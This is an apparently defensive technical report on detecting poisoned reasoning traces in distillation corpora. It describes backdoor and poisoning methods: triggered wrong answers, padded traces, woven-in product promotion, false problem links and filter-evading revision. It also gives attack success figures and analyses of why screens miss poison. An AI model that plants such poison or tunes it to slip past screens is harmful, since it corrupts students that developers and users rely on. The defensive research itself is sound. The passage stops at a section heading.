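# Screening Reasoning Distillation Corpora for Poisoned and Manipulated Traces

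## How reasoning corpora are made and how a screen is measured

Reasoning distillation trains a language model, the student, on step-by-step solutions that another model, the teacher, has written. The text between a question and its final answer is a reasoning trace, which includes the teacher's calculations, checks and abandoned attempts. A student that trains on enough of these traces learns to work through problems much as the teacher does.

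Many developers download traces that others have collected and published instead of querying a teacher themselves. Anyone who can change those traces can change what the student learns, even if every question and final answer stays correct. Poison usually means records that someone has deliberately altered or added to give the student a behaviour its developer does not want. A screen is any procedure that decides, before training, which records to keep, remove or inspect. Researchers have proposed screens that look for statistically unusual traces, invalid steps, disagreement between models, and unknown or false origins. How much any of them helps depends partly on how people build these corpora and partly on arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

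### What a record holds

A record has three parts: a question, a reasoning trace and a final answer. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) uses the expected sum of two fair dice as an example. A short trace adds the two averages, 3.5 + 3.5, to get 7. Another might start to list all 36 outcomes, drop the list halfway and go back to adding the averages. Both traces are legitimate and end in 7. Accepting such detours makes screening harder, because a malicious detour can look much like a legitimate one.

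Developers usually train the student by supervised fine-tuning. Given the question, the student predicts the teacher's text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. A trace is usually much longer than the answer, so most of the tokens the student learns to predict are in the trace.

### How builders assemble a public corpus

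OpenThoughts is a well-documented series of open corpora from a group of universities and the company Bespoke Labs. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe running more than 1,000 experiments to choose the steps for building its third generation, OpenThoughts3-1.2M.

The team began with 27 candidate sources of questions for code, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. People had written some of the questions, on forums and in contests, and a language model had written others, either from web pages and textbooks or with almost no starting material. To compare the sources, the team trained a test student model on 31,600 records from each. Training on the best one or two sources worked better than training on a mixture of sixteen. The team then used a language model to narrow the pool. For code, they kept the questions the model rated hardest, and for mathematics and science,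 they kept the questions that drew the longest responses.

The team then removed exact duplicates of mathematics and science questions but did not deduplicate the code questions. Because this step compares only questions, two traces with the same odd passage would both remain if they answered different questions.

Then the team queried the teacher, QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, and took sixteen answers to each question. At that rate, 1.2 million records need only about 75,000 questions. NVIDIA reports an even higher ratio for its Llama-Nemotron dataset, with 19.8 million mathematics samples from roughly one million distinct prompts.

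Corpus builders do not always check answers, though a reader might expect that step to catch bad traces. For the earlier OpenThoughts-114K, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, the builders compared mathematics answers with reference answers, ran code against unit tests, and discarded traces that failed. They dropped this step for OpenThoughts3-1.2M because it did not help. In the trials, they generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and trained on 31,600 of those that passed. The student averaged 61.4 on mathematics tests when a language model checked the mathematics answers, and 64.8 when it trained on a random half of the answers.

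The final corpus was therefore released without filtering for correct answers. Wrong final answers are ordinary in such a corpus, so they are weak evidence of tampering. When builders do check answers, they check only the end of the record, so a trace can contain anything as long as it reaches the right number or its code passes the tests.

Some corpora also include records from other corpora. OpenThoughts2-1M, the second in its series, includes 600,000 records from OpenR1-Math, which a different group built. Any poison in OpenR1-Math could have entered OpenThoughts2-1M under the new name, so a developer who trusted the publisher of OpenThoughts2-1M was also trusting the publisher of OpenR1-Math.

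### Sizes, downloads and lengths

Most of these corpora are hosted on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) collected the row counts and monthly downloads of six popular ones. In July 2026, Hugging Face's own counter showed a newer figure for one of the six, as well as figures for two much larger NVIDIA collections that cover more than reasoning.

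| Corpus | Publisher | Rows | Downloads per month | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | Open Thoughts | 228,000 | 76,000 | Chaudhari and colleagues |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | Open R1 | 450,000 | 14,000 | Chaudhari and colleagues |
| OpenMathReasoning | NVIDIA | 5.7 million | 12,000 | Chaudhari and colleagues |
| s1K | Simple Scaling | 1,000 | 2,000 | Chaudhari and colleagues |
| medical-o1-reasoning-SFT | FreedomIntelligence | 90,100 | 10,500 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
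| Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v2 | NVIDIA | 6.34 million | 17,500 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2-SFT-Data | NVIDIA | 15.9 million | 4,310 | Hugging Face, July 2026 |

These row and download counts can mislead. The 228,000 rows of OpenThoughts-114k are exactly twice the 114,000 records that its builders report, and OpenR1-Math-220k shows a similar doubling, probably because the counter adds up subsets that repeat the same records. Download counts can overstate the number of users, since one automated job can fetch the same files every night. They also change over time. The medical corpus had about 6,000 downloads a month when Chaudhari and colleagues counted, and an undated copy of the entry for NVIDIA's OpenMathReasoning lists 13,900 where they found 12,000. Newer kinds of corpus start with few downloads. Open Thoughts now concentrates on training data for agents, which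 are models that carry out tasks, and its undated Hugging Face page lists about 1,070 downloads for an agent set of 94,300 rows.

Trace length matters as much as the number of rows. Foerster and colleagues say traces are often between 4,096 and 20,000 tokens long, so a corpus of 100,000 such records holds about 0.4 to 2 billion tokens of reasoning. That is too much for people to read in full, and running a large model over every token is expensive.

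### Who could alter a trace

Poisoning a corpus is easiest for the person who uploads it. In the attack that Chaudhari and colleagues describe, someone takes a sound corpus, rewrites some of its traces without changing the questions or answers, and publishes the result on Hugging Face or GitHub. Their poisoned corpora still raised student models' scores on standard reasoning tests by 10 to 15%, so a developer who judged such a corpus by benchmark results would conclude it was good.

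The teacher model may be compromised. Foerster and colleagues consider an attacker who uploads a tampered model instead of tampered data. A developer who used that model as a teacher would generate the poisoned traces in house, and the developer's records would correctly show where every trace came from.

The teacher's owner is a third party with access. For commercial reasons, some owners want to stop others from copying their models, and they can alter the traces they release so that students learn less from them. These owners may have no wish to plant a behaviour.

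People inside a company can also access its data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author presents as a rough research note, lists hackers working for a foreign power, a company's own employees, misaligned AI systems, and combinations of these as possible attackers. The author worries most about a model with a secret loyalty to some person or group, and places the catastrophic version of this in a future where AI systems match human experts at AI research. Two of the note's points also apply to today's simpler screens. An attacker who has a copy of the developer's filter can revise the poison until it passes, so the note suggests that companies keep the details of their filters secret. It also treats knowledge of the attacker's specific goal as an extra advantage that an experimenter might give the defending team.

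In practice, screeners usually don't know what behaviour the attacker wants or which records are poisoned, and the corpus may contain no poison at all.

### Detection, false alarms and the likelihood ratio

A screen is measured by its detection rate, which is the share of poisoned records it flags, and its false alarm rate, which is the share of clean records it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a screen that flags every record has a detection rate of 100% and is useless. Most screens score each record, and the developer chooses the cutoff for flagging. A stricter cutoff flags more poisoned records but also more clean ones, so a reported detection rate has to come with the false alarm rate at the same cutoff.

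The likelihood ratio combines them:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

At a ratio of 1, the screen flags clean and poisoned records at the same rate, so it does no better than random deletion. At a ratio of 8, it flags poisoned records at eight times the rate of clean ones.

A screen with a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5% is eight times as likely to flag a poisoned record as a clean one. In a corpus of 100,000 records with 1% poisoned, removing everything it flags would remove about 400 of the 1,000 poisoned records and 4,950 of the 99,000 clean ones.

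| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,350 | 94,650 | 100,000 |

The screen removes 5,350 records, of which 400 (about 7.5%) are poisoned and the rest are clean. This discards 5% of the clean data and lowers the poisoned share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.63%, or 600 of the remaining 94,650 records.

The reason is that clean records outnumber poisoned ones by 99 to 1 before screening. Multiplying the 1 to 99 odds of poison by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives odds of 8 to 99 among the flagged records, which is again 7.5%. For half of the flagged records to be poisoned, the likelihood ratio would have to be 99. If detection stayed at 40%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.4%.

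The screen keeps 60% of the poison and 95% of the clean records, so the odds of poison in the kept data are 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, times what they were before screening. Eliminating false alarms entirely would only lower this factor to 0.60. A lower false alarm rate saves good data and reviewers' time, but making the remaining corpus much cleaner requires a higher detection rate.

A person could inspect the flagged records instead of deleting them, but this would be slow. If traces average 10,000 tokens, at three quarters of a word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 2,700 hours to read all 5,350 flagged traces. This estimate assumes the reader can recognise a poisoned trace immediately, without further checking.

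Deletion can also do less obvious harm, because false alarms do not fall at random. A screen that tends to flag long or oddly formatted traces will remove more clean traces from some kinds of problem than from others. Guha and colleagues' trials of answer filters for mathematics data give an idea of the harm. When they removed answers with long paragraphs, the student averaged 5.7 on code tests, compared with 14.9 when they removed the same number of answers at random. Its mathematics score barely changed, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed the problem.

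Both rates are hard to measure. To estimate the detection rate, a tester makes poisoned records and counts how many the screen flags, so the result may hold only for that kind of poison. To estimate the false alarm rate, the tester needs records known to be clean, and a large downloaded corpus may contain poison. Confirming a low rate also takes many records. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.4%, the tester needs about 750 clean records with no false alarms.

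The share of records flagged in the real corpus would not reveal the attack either. In the example, the screen flags 5.35% of all records, compared with 5% if there were no poison. The false alarm rate could easily vary between clean corpora by more than this 0.35-point difference.

### How much has to go

Whether 600 remaining poisoned records are acceptable depends on how many an attack needs. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in direct tests that the number of poisoned samples mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had long mostly described poison as a percentage, which suggests that a bigger corpus dilutes it.

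Their largest experiment was on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave the bigger models proportionately more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then wrote gibberish.

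The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, which is closer to reasoning distillation. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German whenever a trigger appeared in an English question. They used training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 records. In all three, attack success (the share of triggered test questions on which the model did what the attacker wanted) passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned records. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger gave the same pattern. For the Llama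 runs they fitted a formula,

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where *n* is the number of records in the training set and *β* the number of poisoned ones. Each additional poisoned record multiplies the exponent by 0.86, so the influence of *n* fades quickly. According to the formula, 50% success takes about 17 poisoned records in a training set of 1,000 and about 20 in a training set of 100,000.

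In the worked example, the formula gives a predicted success rate of 86%, its ceiling, for the 1,000 poisoned records present before screening. The rate is still 86% for the 600 that remain afterward, so removing 400 poisoned records and 4,950 clean ones does not lower it. To bring predicted success below 10%, the developer would have to leave only about 11 poisoned records, which means a detection rate of about 99%.

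I would not rely on that 99%, because it comes from one curve, and Souly and colleagues warn that quite different formulas could fit the same data.

If an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned records, a screen has to let through fewer than that number. A lower percentage of poisoned records does not by itself show that the screen has worked. This general point is more certain than the exact number an attack needs.

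An attacker can also insert extra records to make up for those the screen removes. If 90 surviving records are enough for the attack, an attacker facing a 40% detection rate can insert 150 and expect 90 to get through. At a 95% detection rate, the attacker has to insert 1,800, which is nearly 2% of a corpus of 100,000 and much harder to slip in. A modest screen is therefore most useful against an attacker who can place only a few records. If the attacker managed just 100, the 40% screen would leave 60, near the bottom of the range in which the German-language attack began to work. But the screen would also discard about 5,000 clean records to remove those 40 poisoned ones.

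When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, the number of poisoned records needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90. Later training on clean data can weaken an attack. In one set of Llama runs with all the poison at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards brought success close to zero. Souly and colleagues also undid much of the German-language attack with 50 to 100 corrective examples, but they wrote those examples knowing what the attack did, which a screener usually does not.

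Their attacks were also simple, with a fixed trigger and an obvious response, and none of them worked through reasoning traces. Foerster and colleagues did poison traces, teaching a 32-billion-parameter model to switch from one mathematics problem to another partway through its reasoning. They added the poisoned traces to s1K, the corpus of about 1,000 records. With 10 poisoned records per pair of problems, none of the test traces switched problems. With 20, about 10% did, and with 50, 58% did, although the final answer followed the switch in only about 12% of cases. The experiment cannot show whether this apparent threshold depends on the number of poisoned records or on their share of the corpus, because the clean part stayed the same size throughout. Other experiments have found that the poisoned share does matter for traits that pass to a student through a whole corpus of ordinary-looking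 text.

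## Kinds of poisoned trace and what a reader of the data would see

An attacker can alter the question, the trace or the final answer, and which screens might work depends on which part the attacker alters. For example, an answer check can expose a wrong final answer but not a change made only to the trace.

| Kind of poison | Question | Trace | Final answer | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
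| Triggered wrong answer | Contains a marker | Contains a bad step | Wrong | A step the question does not call for, and an answer that fails a check |
| Triggered overlong trace | Contains a marker | Padded | Unchanged | Coherent but repetitive reasoning |
| Woven-in content | Unchanged | Carries an extra message | Unchanged | A product, book or claim that the problem does not need |
| False link | Unchanged | Switches to another problem | Unchanged | A statement that two different problems are equivalent |

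Two other kinds, hidden traits and degraded traces, are harder to place in such a table. Hidden traits are preferences that a student model picks up from its teacher's text, even though no reader can find them there. Degraded traces are ones that the teacher's owner has altered to hinder copying, turning them into what *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) calls "poor training data".

Other classifications start from the student model instead of the data. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by what happens to the model's reasoning. In one class a trigger makes the model skip its reasoning, in another a planted rule corrupts the reasoning, and in the last the model generalises from bad examples in its prompt. This helps someone examining a finished model but is less useful for screening a corpus, because the class of corrupted reasoning includes both attacks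 with wrong final answers and the false link, where every answer stays correct.

### Triggered wrong answers

In this kind of poisoned trace, the question contains a marker (the trigger) and is followed by flawed reasoning and a wrong final answer. The student model learns to reason badly when a question contains the trigger and normally otherwise.

*Critical-CoT* (Truong and Le, 2026) proposes a defence against such attacks and tests it on traces poisoned with an extra step. For multiple-choice questions, this step moves the answer one letter forward. For arithmetic questions, it multiplies the correct result by a random number, so a trace that correctly reaches 40 might then multiply it by 1.3 and give 52. The answer follows from the step before it, so the trace looks internally consistent. A reader who worked through the problem would notice that nothing in the question calls for the multiplication.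 The trigger may be harder to spot, since the roughly 50 triggers in these experiments include natural phrases as well as odd strings of characters.

Hu and colleagues list one such attack, ShadowCoT, which trains a model on triggered questions with coherent but flawed reasoning and wrong answers. They give its success rate as above 90%. It lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by less than 1%, by their figures, so testing the student on standard benchmarks would not reveal it.

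An attacker might try to hide the poison by keeping the trigger out of the reasoning. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of triggered attacks on coding agents, tested this. In the full attack, the poisoned traces mention both the trigger and the planted action. Without those mentions, attack success on unfamiliar inputs fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in one model and from 84.1% to zero in another. The second model still misbehaved on 60.9% of inputs that resembled its training data. Half of the training samples were poisoned, far more than most attackers could manage. Even so, the result suggests that an attacker who wants the behaviour to carry over to new inputs has to write it into the trace, where a reader could find it.

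### Checking answers against a reference

A developer can catch triggered wrong answers without reading any traces by using the same check as OpenThoughts-114K, which compares each answer with a trusted reference answer or, for code, runs unit tests. Multiplying a result by a random number or moving a choice by one letter almost always makes the answer wrong, so an accurate comparison would catch almost all of these records.

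The check also discards clean records whose answers happen to be wrong, and there can be many. In s1K, the 1,000-record corpus that several poisoning experiments start from, a language model grader marked only 53.6% of the answers correct. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), who describe building the corpus in *s1*, kept the other records because they wanted the student to learn the reasoning process and did not need every solution to be right.

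Suppose someone added ten triggered wrong answers to s1K. The check would remove all ten, along with about 464 clean records, nearly half the corpus. The detection rate would be 100% and the false alarm rate 46.4%, for a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2. In a corpus whose builders had already discarded wrong answers, the same check would remove almost no clean records.

The reference answers also have to come from outside the corpus, because someone who uploads a poisoned corpus can alter its column of "correct" answers too. Independent references are often available for mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues chose s1K from a pool of 59,029 questions, of which 30,660 came from one collection, NuminaMATH. A developer could look up one of those questions in NuminaMATH and compare the answer. Comparing the wording as well might expose an added trigger.

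Many questions have no reference answer. People can prove the same theorem in different ways, and a request for advice has no single correct reply. If a language model wrote the question, the only answer may be the teacher's own. A triggered wrong answer to any of these questions would go undetected unless a screen that needs no reference answer caught it.

A correct final answer does not make a trace good training data either, even when nobody is attacking. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares traces written with and without seeing the correct answer first, keeping the rest of the pipeline the same. Showing the answer first lowered scores on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, by 16.2 points. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early and then justified it instead of working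 it out. A reader can see this habit before any training, and measuring it in a small sample of traces was enough to rank eight models by how much damage they would do.

*BadThink* (2025) describes an attack that would also pass the answer check. When the trigger appears, the poisoned student writes much longer reasoning than the problem needs, but its final answer stays correct. The attacker aims to waste computation. A reader of the training data would see fluent but repetitive text in a corpus where long traces are normal. Some builders might even favour these records. Muennighoff and colleagues preferred questions with longer traces when they selected s1K, because they took length as a sign of difficulty.

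### Woven-in content

A trace with woven-in content still solves the problem correctly but also carries the attacker's message. Chaudhari and colleagues call their version Thought-Transfer. In most of their experiments, they altered 10 organic chemistry traces among the 1,000 traces in s1K. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on the whole corpus.

In one example from Chaudhari and colleagues, the question is which of three reactants, an iodide, a bromide or a chloride, is best for a Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon-based molecules. The record's answer is the iodide. The altered trace opens with ideas attributed to *The Organic Chemist* by John Doe, a textbook the researchers made up. It then applies a principle from the book to the three reactants, reaches the iodide as its answer, and credits the book again at the end.

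A reader checking the chemistry would find nothing wrong with the conclusion. The repeated mentions of a textbook are suspicious because the problem does not need one. Anyone who looked for the book would find that it does not exist, but this check would fail if an attacker promoted a real product. A text search for the title would find every mention, but only someone who already suspected the book would run one.

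Chaudhari and colleagues also tried a cruder version that appends a second piece of reasoning to the original trace. A reader would see the text jump from the reactants to a question about solvents that the user never asked. This version is easier to notice but worked about as well for the textbook, with 78.7% success against 79.0% for the blended version.

They measured success on 100 new questions about where to learn organic chemistry, a subject that none of the training records covered. The figures below are for the blended version.

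| What the student did | Altered records | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the fictional textbook | 10 of 1,000 | 79% |
| Applied a false rule about aromatic molecules | 10 of 1,000 | 43% |
| Recommended NordVPN, a real product, when asked about online privacy | 10 of 1,000 | 69% |
| Overstated how anonymous a VPN makes its user | 10 of 1,000 | 22% |
| Imported an unverified code library, "bs5", in place of the real "bs4" | 200 of 20,000 | 98% |

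The model did none of the first four before training. The poisoned student never recommended the textbook when asked about other subjects, so a tester would have to ask about chemistry resources to find the problem.

The two VPN results also came from chemistry records. In one altered trace, a comparison between choosing reagents carefully and protecting research data online interrupts the reasoning about reactants. A reader should find this stranger than the mention of a chemistry textbook in a chemistry problem. However, a developer who inspected only the privacy questions in a corpus would miss such records, because they can be about a different subject from the one the attacker cares about. The code result is harder to compare with the others because it used 200 altered records, although they were again 1% of the corpus.

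The false rule was that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic. Aromatic molecules are ring-shaped and unusually stable. The student wrongly classified the cyclopentadienyl anion as non-aromatic, citing the rule. It correctly classified cyclooctatetraene as non-aromatic, but gave the same false reason. Someone who checked only the student's conclusions would catch the first error and miss the second. Chaudhari and colleagues think the false rule succeeded less often than the textbook because it conflicted with correct chemistry the model had learned in pretraining.

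Later training did little to remove the behaviour. A poisoned student with 81% attack success still had 80% after three more passes through a clean set of the same size. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, enough clean fine-tuning almost eliminated one attack. Training a smaller, 3-billion-parameter student to prefer correct over incorrect mathematical reasoning lowered attack success from 60% to 51%, but also lowered its MATH-500 score from 63.8% to 51.2%. It is therefore best to deal with such records before training.

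### Whether the poison improved the student

Chaudhari and colleagues report benchmark gains over the model before training. The 990 untouched traces, out of 1,000, could have produced those gains on their own.

Other experiments with s1K help separate the two effects. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the clean corpus. Foerster and colleagues did the same with a method that takes less compute and trains only a small set of added weights, then repeated the training with poisoned records mixed in. The table also includes GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition for school students.

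| Student | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 78.0% | 39.4% | 20.0% |
| 14B model, s1K with 10 NordVPN traces | 88.2% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| 32B model before training | 84.0% | 49.0% | 26.7% |
| 32B model, clean s1K | 92.6% | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| 32B model, clean s1K, cheaper method | 89.0% | 54.0% | 43.3% |
| 32B model, s1K plus 210 false-link records, cheaper method | 89.8% | 57.6% | 33.3% |

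Clean traces alone substantially raised the 32B model's scores. Chaudhari and colleagues also varied the poisoned share of their corpus from zero to 2%. Attack success rose from 0% to over 80%, but benchmark scores stayed stable, so a clean copy of the corpus would probably have helped the 14B model about as much as the poisoned one did.

Benchmark scores are weak evidence for or against poisoning. A developer would see the poisoned student score far above the original model and close to a student trained on clean data. The last two rows of the table show a drop on AIME24, and all nine poisoned students that Foerster and colleagues tested scored below the clean one on that test. But AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and all nine scored above the clean student on GPQA Diamond. One of the lowest AIME24 scores, 30%, came from the student trained on the fewest poisoned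 records, which had not picked up the planted behaviour.

### False links

A false-link trace contains a false claim that one problem is equivalent to another. The main example from Foerster and colleagues uses a question about the last three digits of x!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to x. The trace starts on that problem, then switches to multiplying the first x Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, where each new number is the sum of the previous two), with a false claim that the two problems are equivalent. The rest of the trace solves the Fibonacci problem, but the record ends with the correct answer to the factorial question.

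For x = 5, the factorial is 120 and the Fibonacci product is 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, so a reader would see a trace that reaches 30 and a final answer of 120. From x = 15 onwards, both products end in 000, so the trace and the answer agree even though the trace solved the wrong problem. Foerster and colleagues chose these problems partly because such coincidences could make the poison less noticeable. The claim that the problems are equivalent is false in every record, but a reader has to question it to notice.

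The poisoned records covered a chain of four problems. Some linked factorials to Fibonacci numbers, others linked Fibonacci numbers to a similar sequence called the Lucas numbers, and others linked Lucas numbers to Mersenne numbers. No record contained the whole chain, so someone reading a single record would see only one false claim. The student sometimes joined the links by itself, but in at most 9% of tests for any two-link part of the chain and 3% for the full chain.

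The poisoned records in the main experiment also contained a short nonsense string at the point where the trace switched problems. A text search could find this string, but the attack still worked without it. The share of test traces that switched problems was 63.75% with the string and 50% without it.

Foerster and colleagues reached that 63.75%, the highest share in the study, by adding 70 poisoned records for each of the three links, or 210 in total, about 17% of the combined corpus. Yet only 14% of the final answers addressed the wrong problem. About 68% of the answers were correct, compared with 73% in the run with 10 records per link, where no traces switched. On two sets of coding problems, 41% and 36% of traces were diverted, but only 9% and 8% of answers were.

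A quarter of the test questions were about the last problem in the chain, which had no onward link. Excluding them raises the share of diverted traces to 85%. The survey by Hu and colleagues lists this attack's success rate as above 80%, which is consistent with that share but far from the result for final answers.

Foerster and colleagues give two reasons for the gap between traces and answers. One is that the student sometimes detects the mismatch and corrects itself. In one test, the student alternated in its trace between reading the question as about factorials and as about Fibonacci numbers, and considered whether a translation from Chinese had caused the confusion, but still solved the wrong problem. Explicit deliberation like this appeared in only 17 of 680 tests. The experimenters did not count a trace as diverted if it returned to the original problem, so corrections within the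 trace cannot explain why diverted traces so often came with correct answers.

Their other reason is that the answer has become detached from the trace. A special marker separates the two in the student's output, and after it the student often returned to the original question. The student learned this from the poisoned records, each of which paired a diverted trace with the right answer to the original question. In a further experiment, they also changed the final answers for the last link in the chain. The share of wrong-problem answers rose to 84% for that link and stayed at about 14% for the first two links, whose records kept their correct answers.

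This second explanation accounts for more of the evidence, and it means the attacker faces a tradeoff between avoiding detection and influencing the student. Correct answers hide the record from an answer check, but they also teach the student to disregard the poisoned reasoning. The attack is much stronger with wrong answers, but comparing them with reference answers can expose it. The diverted traces may still mislead people who read a model's reasoning to check its work.

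Woven-in content mostly avoids this trade-off because the message does not conflict with the record's answer. The answer is the iodide whether or not the trace mentions a textbook. This may be why 10 woven-in traces affected 79% of the relevant responses, while 210 false-link records affected 14% of answers. However, the two studies used different models, training methods and test questions, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

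## Traces that are statistically unusual

An outlier is a record whose measured properties lie far from those of most other records. Screening for outliers doesn't require reference answers or knowledge of the attacker's goal. It assumes that altering a trace changes something measurable, such as its length, its wording or the way a model processes it, and that this change is large compared with the ordinary differences between clean traces.

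The share of poison a screen detects depends heavily on how much the poison raises a trace's score. Suppose the scores of clean traces follow a bell curve, and the developer sets the cutoff so that 5% of clean traces are flagged. If poison raises a trace's score by one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), the screen detects 26% of the poisoned traces. It detects 64% at two standard deviations and 91% at three. Detecting 99%, roughly the rate required in the worked example using the formula from Souly and colleagues, takes a shift of about four.

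Two poisoned traces described earlier make useful tests: the chemistry trace that credits the invented textbook *The Organic Chemist*, and the factorial trace that switches to Fibonacci numbers.

### Length and vocabulary

Length is the easiest property to measure. It is a strong signal when the attacker wants to waste computation, as in *BadThink*, where a triggered response to a trivial question is over 8,000 tokens long instead of a few hundred.

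Length is a poor signal for detecting the two test traces. Chaudhari and colleagues found that appending a second piece of reasoning made traces much longer, but an attacker who uses a language model to blend the textbook into the original reasoning can tell the model to keep the usual length. In the factorial trace, Foerster and colleagues kept only a few sentences of the original reasoning, so the trace is only slightly longer than an ordinary Fibonacci trace. They also tried joining two complete traces, which would have been easier to spot by length, but that attack worked poorly.

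A developer could instead compare vocabulary by counting how often each phrase occurs in the suspect corpus and in a trusted one of similar size and subject matter. Suppose "The Organic Chemist" occurs in ten traces of the suspect corpus and none of the trusted one. If the phrase were equally common in both, the chance of all ten falling in the suspect corpus would be 1 in 1,024. However, a corpus contains a huge number of phrases, and among 100,000 harmless ones that each occur in ten traces, about 100 would show the same pattern by chance. Differences in topic would add many more.

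Still, a person can read a list of a few hundred phrases far more quickly than thousands of traces, and might notice a book by "John Doe". The factorial trace would be harder to find this way, because "factorial", "Fibonacci" and "equivalent" are all ordinary words in mathematics and only the optional nonsense string would stand out.

Broader measures of style can help a little. *BadThink* trained a classifier to separate clean from attacked traces by features such as word variety, sentence length and punctuation. Its accuracy was 88.89% when the attack repeated the reasoning, but only 66.67% when a language model wrote the padding, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier also trained on labelled examples of the attack, which a screener would not normally have.

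### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given language model. The model reads the question and then the trace, and at each position it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The surprisal of a token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, in units called nats. A token with a probability of 61% has a surprisal of 0.5 nats, and one with a probability of 13.5% has a surprisal of 2.0. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal:

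$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid q, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here *q* is the question, *T* is the number of tokens in the trace, and *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. A developer who screens by perplexity usually removes the records with the highest values.

The averaging causes trouble in long traces. Take a trace of 5,000 tokens with an average surprisal of 0.50 nats, and suppose an attacker replaces 100 of those tokens with text at 2.0 nats. The new average is

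$$\frac{4{,}900 \times 0.5 + 100 \times 2.0}{5{,}000} = 0.53$$

The poison raises the trace's perplexity from 1.65 to 1.70, or about 3%, even though each inserted token has four times the surprisal of the tokens around it. If average surprisal per token has a standard deviation of 0.1 nats across clean traces, the poison raises this trace's average by only 0.3 standard deviations. A cutoff that flags 5% of clean traces would then catch about 9% of the poisoned ones.

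### Scoring short windows

Scoring the trace in short pieces restores the signal. If the developer divides the trace into 50 windows of 100 tokens and the insertion fills one of them, that window has a perplexity of 7.4, while its neighbours stay at about 1.65. Overlapping the windows would help when an insertion would otherwise be split between two of them.

Flagging a trace when any of its windows crosses the cutoff produces more false alarms on longer traces. If each clean window has a 1% chance of crossing the cutoff, independently of the others, the chance that at least one window in a clean 50-window trace crosses it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%.

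| Trace length | Windows | Clean traces flagged at 1% per window | Clean traces flagged at 0.1% per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 41 | 34% | 4% |
| 5,000 tokens | 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 20,000 tokens | 200 | 87% | 18% |

Surprising windows in a real trace probably occur together, which would make the true figures somewhat lower. Instead of relying on the formula, a developer can find the most surprising window in each known clean trace and use those values to set separate cutoffs for short and long traces. With a single cutoff, the screen will mostly remove long traces.

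ONION, an older screen, shows that giving a test many chances to flag a text can cause many false positives, even when the texts are short. It removes one word at a time and flags the text if any removal lowers its perplexity by more than a cutoff. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested it in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) on poison that used rare words as triggers, with the cutoff at zero, so any drop counted. ONION detected all the poison but also flagged between 58.7% and 85.4% of the clean examples, depending on the dataset, which gives a likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 1.7.

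In the two test traces, the textbook's title should have high surprisal only at its first mention, because later mentions are easy to predict from the context. If 12 tokens of the first mention have a surprisal of 5 nats each, a 100-token window containing them has a perplexity of only about 2.8. Clean chemistry traces also contain high-surprisal passages, including molecules written as strings such as "Ic1ccc2ncccc2c1", and some windows containing such passages may well have higher perplexity.

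In the factorial trace, the surprisal should come mainly from the sentence that connects to the Fibonacci problem. Some connecting sentences begin with "Alternatively", as a legitimate change of approach might. The rest of the trace is a normal Fibonacci solution and should be easy to predict after that sentence. The optional nonsense string might have very high surprisal, but three tokens at 10 nats each would raise the perplexity of a 5,000-token trace by only 0.6%.

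### The perplexity test on woven-in traces

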